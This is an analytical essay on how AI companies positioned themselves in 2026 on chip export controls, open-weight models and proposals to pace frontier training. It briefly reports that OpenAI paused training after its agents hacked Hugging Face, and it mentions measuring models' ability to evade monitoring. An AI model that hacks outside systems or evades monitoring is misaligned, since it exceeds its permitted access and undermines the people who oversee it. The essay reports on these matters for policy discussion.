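Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, not the reverse, so OpenAI earns nothing directly when Nvidia sells a chip in China. Its reason to stay quiet about exports would be to protect its next deal with Nvidia, or its place in the queue while chips are scarce. OpenAI could have this motive without any threat from Nvidia. A threat would also have been odd, since carrying it out would harm a large customer in which Nvidia had just invested $30 billion.

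The timing fits this explanation reasonably well. OpenAI asked for stronger controls in June, after the investment but before the guarantee, and had reportedly stopped pressing for them by October. However, OpenAI already depended on Nvidia's chips in March 2025, when it suggested widening the controls. Its attention to chip controls had also faded earlier, by October 2025, four months before Nvidia completed the investment. A defender of this explanation could reply that the two companies had announced a plan for up to $100 billion of investment that September, before OpenAI's attention faded.

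Microsoft and Amazon count against the theory, because both buy very large numbers of Nvidia chips yet reportedly backed the GAIN AI Act. But neither needed Nvidia's money, and Amazon's support was private.

### Nvidia's money at Anthropic

Anthropic is the better comparison because Nvidia invested in it too. In November 2025, the two companies announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic had already supported the Diffusion Rule and, according to unnamed sources, the GAIN AI Act.

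Anthropic's position didn't soften after Nvidia invested in it. Axios reported that within three months Dario Amodei was in Congress promoting a ban on sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, a ban David Sacks opposed. In September 2026 Anthropic left its trade association over the three chip bills. An investment from Nvidia therefore doesn't always stop a company from supporting chip restrictions.

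The comparison with Anthropic rules out the theory that any company that takes Nvidia's money adopts its position on export controls, but the money might still influence a company that depends on Nvidia more, as OpenAI does. Nvidia's investment in Anthropic was at most a third of its investment in OpenAI, and Anthropic runs much of its work on chips from Amazon and Google. OpenAI was adding other suppliers in 2026, including AMD, but it had tied the Ohio site to Nvidia alone. Anthropic had also spent years warning in public about Chinese access to chips, so going quiet would have hurt its credibility more.

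### OpenAI and the White House

A lobbyist gave Politico a different reason for OpenAI's silence: "They got the message." The lobbyist said there was no appetite to challenge the president at that moment.

President Trump's administration had opposed new chip limits since the fight over the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Fear of the president can therefore explain OpenAI's silence only if something made the company more afraid in 2026.

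In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. OpenAI released the model family, GPT-5.6, to the general public in July, after saying the government had given it the go-ahead. Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

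Lutnick's department, which runs the chip controls, had just used similar powers to ban foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, forcing Anthropic to disable both for a short time. So by July, OpenAI had good reason to think that the officials it would be contradicting on chips could delay its main product.

Chip export controls could also delay OpenAI's data centres abroad. The company had explored sites in the United Arab Emirates, Argentina and Norway, and it relied on Oracle to help it deal with the controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025). A company that needs export licences, even through a partner, has an extra reason to stay on good terms with the department that issues them.

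But OpenAI publicly disagreed with the administration on other subjects. In its June framework, it proposed that a civilian agency oversee the safety of frontier models, the same week that Trump assigned the National Security Agency to evaluate their risks. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) called the difference slight. In September, OpenAI backed mandatory national safety rules and a measure for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI would probably not have done all this if it generally feared the White House.

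The fear would have to be specific to chips, which is plausible because Trump had personally taken up chip sales in his dealings with China. Altman and Jensen Huang were both expected at Trump's state dinner for Xi Jinping in September (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The guest list is weak evidence, but campaigning against chip sales would have been awkward that month.

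Anthropic's case complicates this explanation too, because it kept campaigning even though the administration treated it more harshly than OpenAI. Perhaps Anthropic had less goodwill to lose, or perhaps OpenAI saw what had happened to Anthropic and wanted to avoid the same treatment.

### A change of view

OpenAI may have changed its mind. It had done so on state safety bills, which Lehane attributed to a jump in what the models could do. There is no similar explanation for chips. If OpenAI had come to believe Huang's argument that selling to China keeps Huawei weak, it would presumably have said so publicly, and Nvidia would probably have quoted it. More capable models would also be a reason to worry more about Chinese access to compute.

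OpenAI's documents are easier to explain if it consistently believed in controls but was more willing to lobby for them at some times than at others. It is also unlikely to have changed its mind twice in 2026, because the evidence on this question changes slowly.

### The return in November

Huang resigned in November after reports of a romantic relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. On 12 November, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The report that OpenAI was backing the effort came out at almost the same time.

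OpenAI still had Nvidia's $30 billion and the Ohio guarantee, so its financial dependence hadn't changed in those weeks. But offending Nvidia had become less risky, because Nvidia was leaderless and had fewer allies in Washington. Offending the president had also become less risky, because OpenAI would be siding with the Republican Speaker. Reluctance to offend Nvidia and reluctance to offend the president both predict that OpenAI would speak up in November, so the timing can't show which explanation is right. It fits either one better than it fits an explanation based on chip holdings or a change of view.

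The scandal may have been a coincidence. Supporters of the bills planned to make their push after the midterm elections, so OpenAI may have seen little point in using its political influence in October. The Politico story may also have pushed OpenAI to act by making its silence known to Congress and its own staff.

OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia and its fear of the president can be told apart only if they push it in different directions, for example if the White House turns against chip sales while Nvidia's position stays strong. So far they have moved together. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and Trump claimed the credit, according to NPR. His return restored some of both pressures just before the final bargaining over the defence bill. If OpenAI keeps lobbying for the chip limits through December, neither pressure can have been decisive on its own.

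## Meta and other developers of open-weight models

At the end of 2025 only Google and Microsoft owned more AI chips than Meta, yet Meta had opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the view that large holders favour restrictions. For several years Meta published the weights of its best models, and this may explain its position on restrictions better than its chip holdings do. The positions of developers with few chips help to test this explanation.

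### What publishing the weights changes

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor how people use the copies they download, cut off anyone who misuses them or replace a faulty version, as it could if it had kept the weights private.

Duties tied to harm therefore cost an open-weight developer more than a closed one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flaw in a model causes one harmful incident a month, for which the law makes the developer pay $10 million. A closed developer that repairs the model after a month pays $10 million. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but if people keep using the old one for three years, the developer pays $360 million.

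A requirement to publish a safety plan burdens open-weight and closed-weight developers about equally, and some rules are easier on open models. The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights from its export limits. The EU's AI Act also has an open-source exemption, but it does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). An open-weight developer therefore has a special reason to oppose liability and limits on release, but no special reason to support or oppose controls on chip exports.

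Those export controls lose some of their force once a model is public. They might stop a foreign laboratory from training a model like Meta's newest open one, but they would do little to stop anyone from running it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 408 gigabytes, and Meta advertises the model as running on a desktop Mac.

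### Meta closes its best models

Anyone could download Meta's Llama models, which first appeared in 2023. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company needed to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", Fortune (2025) reported. Meta then set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and prioritized models it could keep private and charge for, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted in Jewish World Review. It released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. But its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said Meta would not publish its strongest model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型*, 2026).

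Muse Spark Open may well fall below the usual legal threshold for compute. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data, so reaching the threshold would take about 400 trillion tokens:

6 × 42 billion × 400 trillion ≈ 10^26 FLOP

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six FLOP per parameter per token, puts the training compute at about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is rough because it leaves out some later stages of training, which can use a lot of compute. But a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss this model, whose weights Meta gives away, while covering the models Meta keeps private.

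Meta's resistance to regulation didn't ease much as it closed its best models, which suggests that publishing weights was not the main reason for it. In 2024 Meta complained that SB 1047 would discourage open releases. In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg objected to any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month", which would cover closed models too. He argued that competitors copy new ideas within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable. But a delay that applied to every American laboratory would not change which of them was ahead, so his argument depends on foreign developers who would not have to wait.

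Zuckerberg did accept some oversight. He proposed that leading laboratories give the government copies of new models partway through training, along with engineers to help it protect critical systems. He also said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them, and suggested a similar process for the whole industry. In September he signed a voluntary White House pact on AI safeguards. Under all of these measures, the company would still decide when to release a model, whereas a legal testing period would take away that control. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right about the importance of open-source AI.

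In the same essay, Zuckerberg made Meta's clearest statement on chips, writing that export controls had slowed foreign laboratories and that continuing them was "the right strategic move". Meta had taken no known position on the Diffusion Rule or the GAIN AI Act. As the conditional claim predicts, Meta, the third-largest owner of AI chips, supports a restriction that affects its Chinese competitors and Nvidia but resists delays that would affect Meta itself. However, endorsing existing controls commits Meta to less than backing one of the three bills in Congress would.

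However, Meta opposed another restriction on the same competitors. In July, Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that the United States should not ban Chinese AI models (Constantin, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*). A ban would have removed the strongest open-weight competition Meta faced. By Lambert's count (2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*), more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western ones before Muse Spark Open and a model from Reflection AI came out in October. Meta may have feared that a ban on foreign open models would lead to limits on its own, but a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have had reason to support one.

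### Meta's election money

Meta put $65 million into four super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, citing a New York Times investigation). It was the company's biggest investment in elections so far. The committees backed Democrats and Republicans in the primaries, particularly in states that were considering AI laws or a halt to new data centres.

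A halt would have hurt Meta as well as its smaller competitors, because Meta was still building data centres and even renting extra capacity. But it would also have made Meta's many existing data centres more valuable, so Meta might have welcomed one if it had wanted to use its holdings against those competitors.

Two of the groups refunded $25 million in July and August 2026. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" without explaining them. The remaining $40 million is still a large sum. By comparison, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the rival super PAC networks linked to executives of OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million concerned one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Sledge also found that AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, which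 observers attributed to public anger about data centres and jobs. Meta may have pulled back for the same reason, so the refunds are poor evidence that it had become more supportive of regulation.

### The letter of 24 July

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctioning Chinese laboratories for "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed developers stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones.

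Two days after that report, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open weights. The signatories of the first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Reflection, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Jensen Huang promoted it in his first ever tweet.

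The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they opposed prohibition because people defending computer systems need models as good as the attackers'. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

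The letter does not mention China, chip exports or compute thresholds, so a company could sign it and still favour export controls, as Meta did. Its preference for rules based on demonstrated harms is hard to reconcile with a law like SB 1047, which would have imposed duties before any harm occurred.

Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and the list had grown to 235 signatories by 2 August. The version preserved in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes seven of the nine largest holders of compute at the end of 2025: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, CoreWeave and SpaceX. The other two, Anthropic and Oracle, are not on it. Compute holdings can't explain who signed, because hundreds of small software companies and investors signed the same text.

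Many signatories had a commercial reason other than releasing models. A free model still needs chips to run on, so cheap models increase demand for chips. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell sell the hardware, and CoreWeave, TensorWave and the big cloud providers rent it out. Others, such as Uber and DoorDash, could use cheaper models in their own products. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 small technology companies, called a ban on open models an "existential threat" to hundreds of businesses, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

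OpenAI conceded little by signing the letter, although its signature looks like a change of mind within days. It had already released an open model, and its spokesperson had told Axios that Chinese progress was no argument against openness. The letter also allowed for legal action against unlawful distillation, which OpenAI wanted. Refusing to sign, by contrast, was already hurting Anthropic.

### Why Anthropic did not sign

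Anthropic was the only major company that did not directly sign the letter, according to Curi, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, criticized its absence. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Anthropic had made much the same case as the letter in June, during the brief ban on Fable 5.

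Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses, but he rejected their claims about safety. He thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop, and that wide access to powerful models would help attackers more than defenders.

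He gave the example of a capable model that might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Zuckerberg took the opposite view in his essay, published two weeks later. He argued that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge, and that developers should adjust if harmful cases emerge. Developers can make such adjustments to a closed model, but they can't withdraw an open one after releasing it.

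Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban:

- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling;
- action against large-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He linked the first two through compute. Distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, so a Chinese lab can use it to get around part of a chip ban. He thought it could bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Zuckerberg wants to protect distillation, on the principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe. Each man's view suits his company, since Anthropic has some of the models most worth copying and Meta has been trying to catch up.

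All three measures would help Anthropic commercially. Even the tests would, because they would be harder for Meta or Reflection to pass. Anthropic could pass with its filters and monitoring in place, while a fair test of an open model has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. But a ban would have helped Anthropic more directly, as Amodei admitted when he argued against it. He also pointed to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. His position resembles the one he took on SB 1047, where he also accepted duties on his own company.

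### Developers with fewer chips

Hugging Face signed the first version of the letter and was a founding member of the AI Alliance, which opposed SB 1047. Mistral, the leading French developer, also signed the letter on the first day. Mistral isn't consistently open, and it had not yet released the weights of Mistral Large 4 when it announced the model in October. Neither company has a known position on chip exports.

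The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, goes further than any of them by publishing its training data and code along with the weights. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, describes Ai2's models as fully open and mostly small. Their size puts them far below any compute threshold in American law. Ai2, the most open American developer, did not sign the letter, and neither did the most prominent closed one.

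Chinese developers predictably oppose chip limits. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would complain about the embargo just as much if his company kept its weights secret, because the controls depend on where a company is based. A shortage of chips may even encourage a laboratory to publish its weights, since users then supply the computing power to run the model. If this is partly why DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs, chip holdings influence release strategy, and it is hard to tell which of the two explains a company's position on restrictions.

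### Release strategy as a predictor

The table shows holdings at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Strongest models in 2026 | Holdings | SB 1047 | July letter | Chip controls on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Closed | 4.98 owned | Against | Signed within days | No position of its own known |
| Meta | Closed, with weaker open ones | 2.31 owned | Against | Signed on the first day | In favour of continuing them |
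| OpenAI | Closed | 1.74 rented | Against | Signed within days | In favour, with quiet periods |
| Anthropic | Closed | 1.19 rented | Qualified approval | Did not sign | In favour |
| Nvidia | Open | Little beyond unsold stock | None known | Signed on the first day | Against |
| Reflection AI | Open | About 0.05 rented in 2026 | None known | Signed on the first day | None known |
| Mistral | Partly open | Unknown | None known | Signed on the first day | None known |
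| Ai2 | Fully open | Unknown | None known | Did not sign | None known |
| DeepSeek | Open | Unknown | None known | Did not sign | Founder called them his main constraint |

On the letter's first day, release strategy predicted fairly well which American and European developers signed. Most developers with a serious commitment to open weights signed, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Chip holdings did not help predict who signed, since Google had the most compute and Reflection had hardly any. But it is not surprising that companies that publish weights would defend doing so, and the pattern broke down within days, when Google and OpenAI signed.

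Release strategy is a worse predictor of companies' positions on compute restrictions. Meta and xAI had both published the weights of large models by August 2024, but Meta opposed SB 1047 while xAI's founder, Elon Musk, supported it. Developers of closed models were also split on the bill. Meta and Anthropic agree on chip exports, although they disagree about open models. Nvidia disagrees with both on exports because it sells the chips.

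Even where a company's release strategy matches its position, the strategy may not be the reason for the position. Amodei worries that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its weights are released. A company that believed this would keep its weights private and support mandatory testing even if the testing put no burden on competitors.

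## Proposals in 2026 to slow or limit frontier training

Amodei had already accepted duties on his own company in 2024. In the second half of 2026, he and the heads of OpenAI went further and called for limits on how fast or how far their own models could advance. Export controls mostly harm Nvidia and Chinese developers, so an American laboratory can support them while losing little itself. A limit on frontier training also harms the laboratory, unless it slows competitors more.

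### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, began with 1,134 signatures from people at companies building frontier models. They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Microsoft employees also signed, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

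The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the tools as a precaution in case a slowdown became necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, set no limits on compute or capability, and was not binding.

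An employee's signature is also weak evidence of the employer's position. Meta staff signed, and about two weeks later Mark Zuckerberg objected to any policy that would slow American releases by even a month. OpenAI responded as a company, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to help build the tools, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had recently paused its own model training after its agents hacked Hugging Face. That pause is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to make sacrifices than its statement is.

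### Amodei's waiting period

In a September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators in each laboratory, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. In November he turned the plan into what he called an early outline of possible legislation.

Under the outline, companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a training run, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. These powers would depend on what a model can do and how safe it is, with training compute used at most to decide which models to examine.

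The waiting period would bar a developer, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building ever stronger successors faster than people can check them. As worded, the rule would not stop the developer from selling the model during that time.

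A hypothetical example shows how the wait could affect a laboratory's lead. Suppose the next model takes 12 months of work at the current pace, and using the newest model doubles that pace. Without a wait, the laboratory finishes in six months. With a 90-day wait, it works at the current pace for three months and then does the remaining nine months of work in four and a half, so it finishes six weeks later. A rival that does not have to wait gains six weeks on the laboratory, but if the rival has to wait too, it loses the same six weeks and the gap stays the same.

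The rule's effect depends on the baseline for "significantly greater." If the baseline is the best model anywhere, only the leader has to wait, and smaller rivals can catch up. If it is the company's own previous model, every frontier developer has to wait, and the current ranking is more likely to last. Nobody can enforce a wait on a model that anyone can download, so an open-weight developer whose model triggered the rule would probably have to delay publishing it.

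Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of the 60-to-90-day wait. Applying it to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate is very uncertain, and Lifland wanted a longer wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). These steps are hard to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs, because they put no burden on competitors. They are also small. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Investors don't seem to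 have expected much damage, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning.

### OpenAI's shared ceiling

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

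This proposal would limit capability, but only for the laboratories that agreed to it. Of all the proposals, it would at first favor smaller rivals the most, because the leader would stop at the ceiling while others caught up. After that, the companies with the most safety researchers would probably be the first to prove that they could go past the ceiling.

A ceiling needs a yardstick, and Pachocki had suggested one eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training:

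perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and at one in four it has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the exponent alone, which they call the loss, and lower values are better for both measures.

Under a perplexity limit, a company with a million spare chips could push pretraining no further than a company with a fraction as many. A laboratory with better algorithms would hit the limit sooner and with less compute. OpenAI also gave up some secrecy by publishing its own measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that they show competitors where the company stands.

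### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss curve and gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit.

Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

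Kaplan also thought a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. If the rules limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a company with many chips could still put them to use.

His alternative is to track three more things: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggested these could work alongside Amodei's waiting period. These measurements don't limit anything until somebody attaches a rule to them.

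| Proposal | What it would limit | Whom it would bind | Could a smaller rival catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Nobody | Yes |
| Amodei's waiting period | Speed | Developers of much stronger models, by law | Yes, if only the leader has to wait |
| Amodei's power to block | Capability without adequate safeguards | Frontier developers, by law | Only until its own models need approval |
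| Altman and Brockman's limits | Capability | Laboratories that agree | Yes, up to the shared limit |
| Kaplan's measures | Nothing by themselves | Nobody | Depends on the rule attached |

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan's article also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. This matters more for existing law than for the argument about loss. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, repeated the claim on X and added that people tend to overestimate the company's training compute, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may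 well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Any requirement applied to individual models at that level would miss most of the Claude models of 2026. Better algorithms have let developers outperform the models of 2024 without reaching the threshold.

A well-funded start-up can rent enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed one in about two and a half days. Most of a large developer's compute must therefore go to other things, such as serving customers and running experiments, and a cap on the size of single training runs would hardly restrain the developer.

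The AI Futures Project, the research group where Lifland works, prefers caps on all the compute a company spends on research to the capability thresholds Amodei favours. Under a uniform cap, the companies with the most chips would lose the most. Kaplan's figures show that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, which explains Anthropic's preference for another approach better than self-interest does. The forum post concludes that international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters may fail, because smaller clusters could soon be enough to train dangerous models.

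### Sacks's charge

David Sacks has argued in several forms that these plans amount to regulatory capture. After the November essay, he argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of the proposed duties. In October, he had attacked a draft bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced part of his post. Sacks allowed that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

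Sacks has a point on compute alone. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and Reflection AI could get there in six days with the chips it rents. But Anthropic's June framework combined the same threshold with minimums for revenue or research spending. Sacks is right if the draft dropped those minimums, but if it kept them, it would exempt nearly every start-up. Even then, "eventually" is fair, because fixed dollar amounts catch more companies as an industry grows.

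Sacks titled his post with the question of whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier, and Kaplan's disclosure seven weeks later partly answered it. A threshold has to be below 10^26 FLOP to cover most of the 2026 Claude models, but one that low will also cover companies far from the frontier unless the law adds a test of revenue or capability. The lower threshold would at least cover Anthropic's own models, which would be surprising if the company were trying to burden only others.

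In September, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, Sacks told Amodei, "Go ahead, you guys are the frontier," meaning that companies that wanted to slow down could do it without a law. The standard reply is that this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. Anthropic's 14-day wait partly does what Sacks suggested, and the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law show how much further Anthropic would go if its competitors had to do the same.

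Amodei's case for coordinated pacing supports the charge better than the argument about compliance costs does. His September essay claimed that such pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies that agree to hold back their products together are usually breaking antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. This resembles Stigler's account of industries asking the state to help them limit output. The comparison is limited, though, because Amodei's plan would leave companies free to sell the models they have, and a slower frontier hurts the leaders by giving cheap open-weight models more time to catch up.

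Two other parts of the November essay weigh against Sacks's argument. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both passages. An incumbent seeking protection would normally want one national rule and immunity for following it.

### Principles, drafts and bills

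A company risks little by calling for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium in September and said safety was the companies' responsibility. In December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Support for a written bill is stronger evidence of a company's position, because others can hold the company to the bill's details.

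By that standard the November proposals are weak. Amodei offered principles for a law, and Altman and Brockman offered a starting point for standards among companies. The only specific bills Amodei supports in the essay are the three chip measures attached to the defence bill, whose costs fall mainly on Nvidia, foreign toolmakers and China. A critic could fairly say that he offers only outlines when the costs would fall on Anthropic. In his defence, there was no bill with a waiting period for him to endorse, and the October draft may be an attempt to supply one. Anthropic also backed SB 53 once that bill had a text.

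Two federal proposals did have bill texts. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), which are closer to the first items on Amodei's list than to the waiting period. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which is hostile to the bill, describes it as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. No frontier laboratory has publicly backed the bill, and Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

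### The other companies

Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, and VandeHei and Allen also counted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among its supporters. The three men's support for that plan was not an endorsement of the waiting period, which Amodei proposed later. Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Mistral and Hugging Face have no known position on the November proposals.

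The predictions below assume a waiting period that binds mainly the leaders. Holdings are in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Company | Holdings | Predicted effect | Position on slowing the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 owned | Unclear | Hassabis backed the September call |
| Microsoft | 3 to 3.5 owned | Unclear | None known |
| Meta | 2.31 owned | Probable gain | Zuckerberg against delays, in August |
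| OpenAI | 1.74 rented | Unclear | In favour of shared limits |
| Anthropic | 1.19 rented | Unclear | In favour of a legal wait; adopted a short one |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.55 owned, 0.06 rented | Probable gain | Musk responded favourably in September |
| Nvidia | Little beyond unsold stock | Unclear | None known |

The prediction for the leaders is "unclear" because a waiting period would slow their progress but might also protect their position. Meta and xAI were both behind and had the most to gain from a rule that held the leaders back, but while Musk welcomed the idea, Zuckerberg had argued against delay. Zuckerberg was writing about three months before Amodei proposed the waiting period, and he was thinking of delays to releases, which would have held up Meta's models too. Musk had been renting a large share of his chips to Anthropic since May, so he had a stake in its success as well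 as in catching up with it.

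## Do holdings predict positions across the cases?

The nine companies took a side in 27 of the 54 possible pairings of company and measure. At least one AI company supported each of the six measures, and at least one opposed it. These splits make it hard to generalize about what "Big Tech" or "the labs" want, but chip holdings could still explain which companies took which side.

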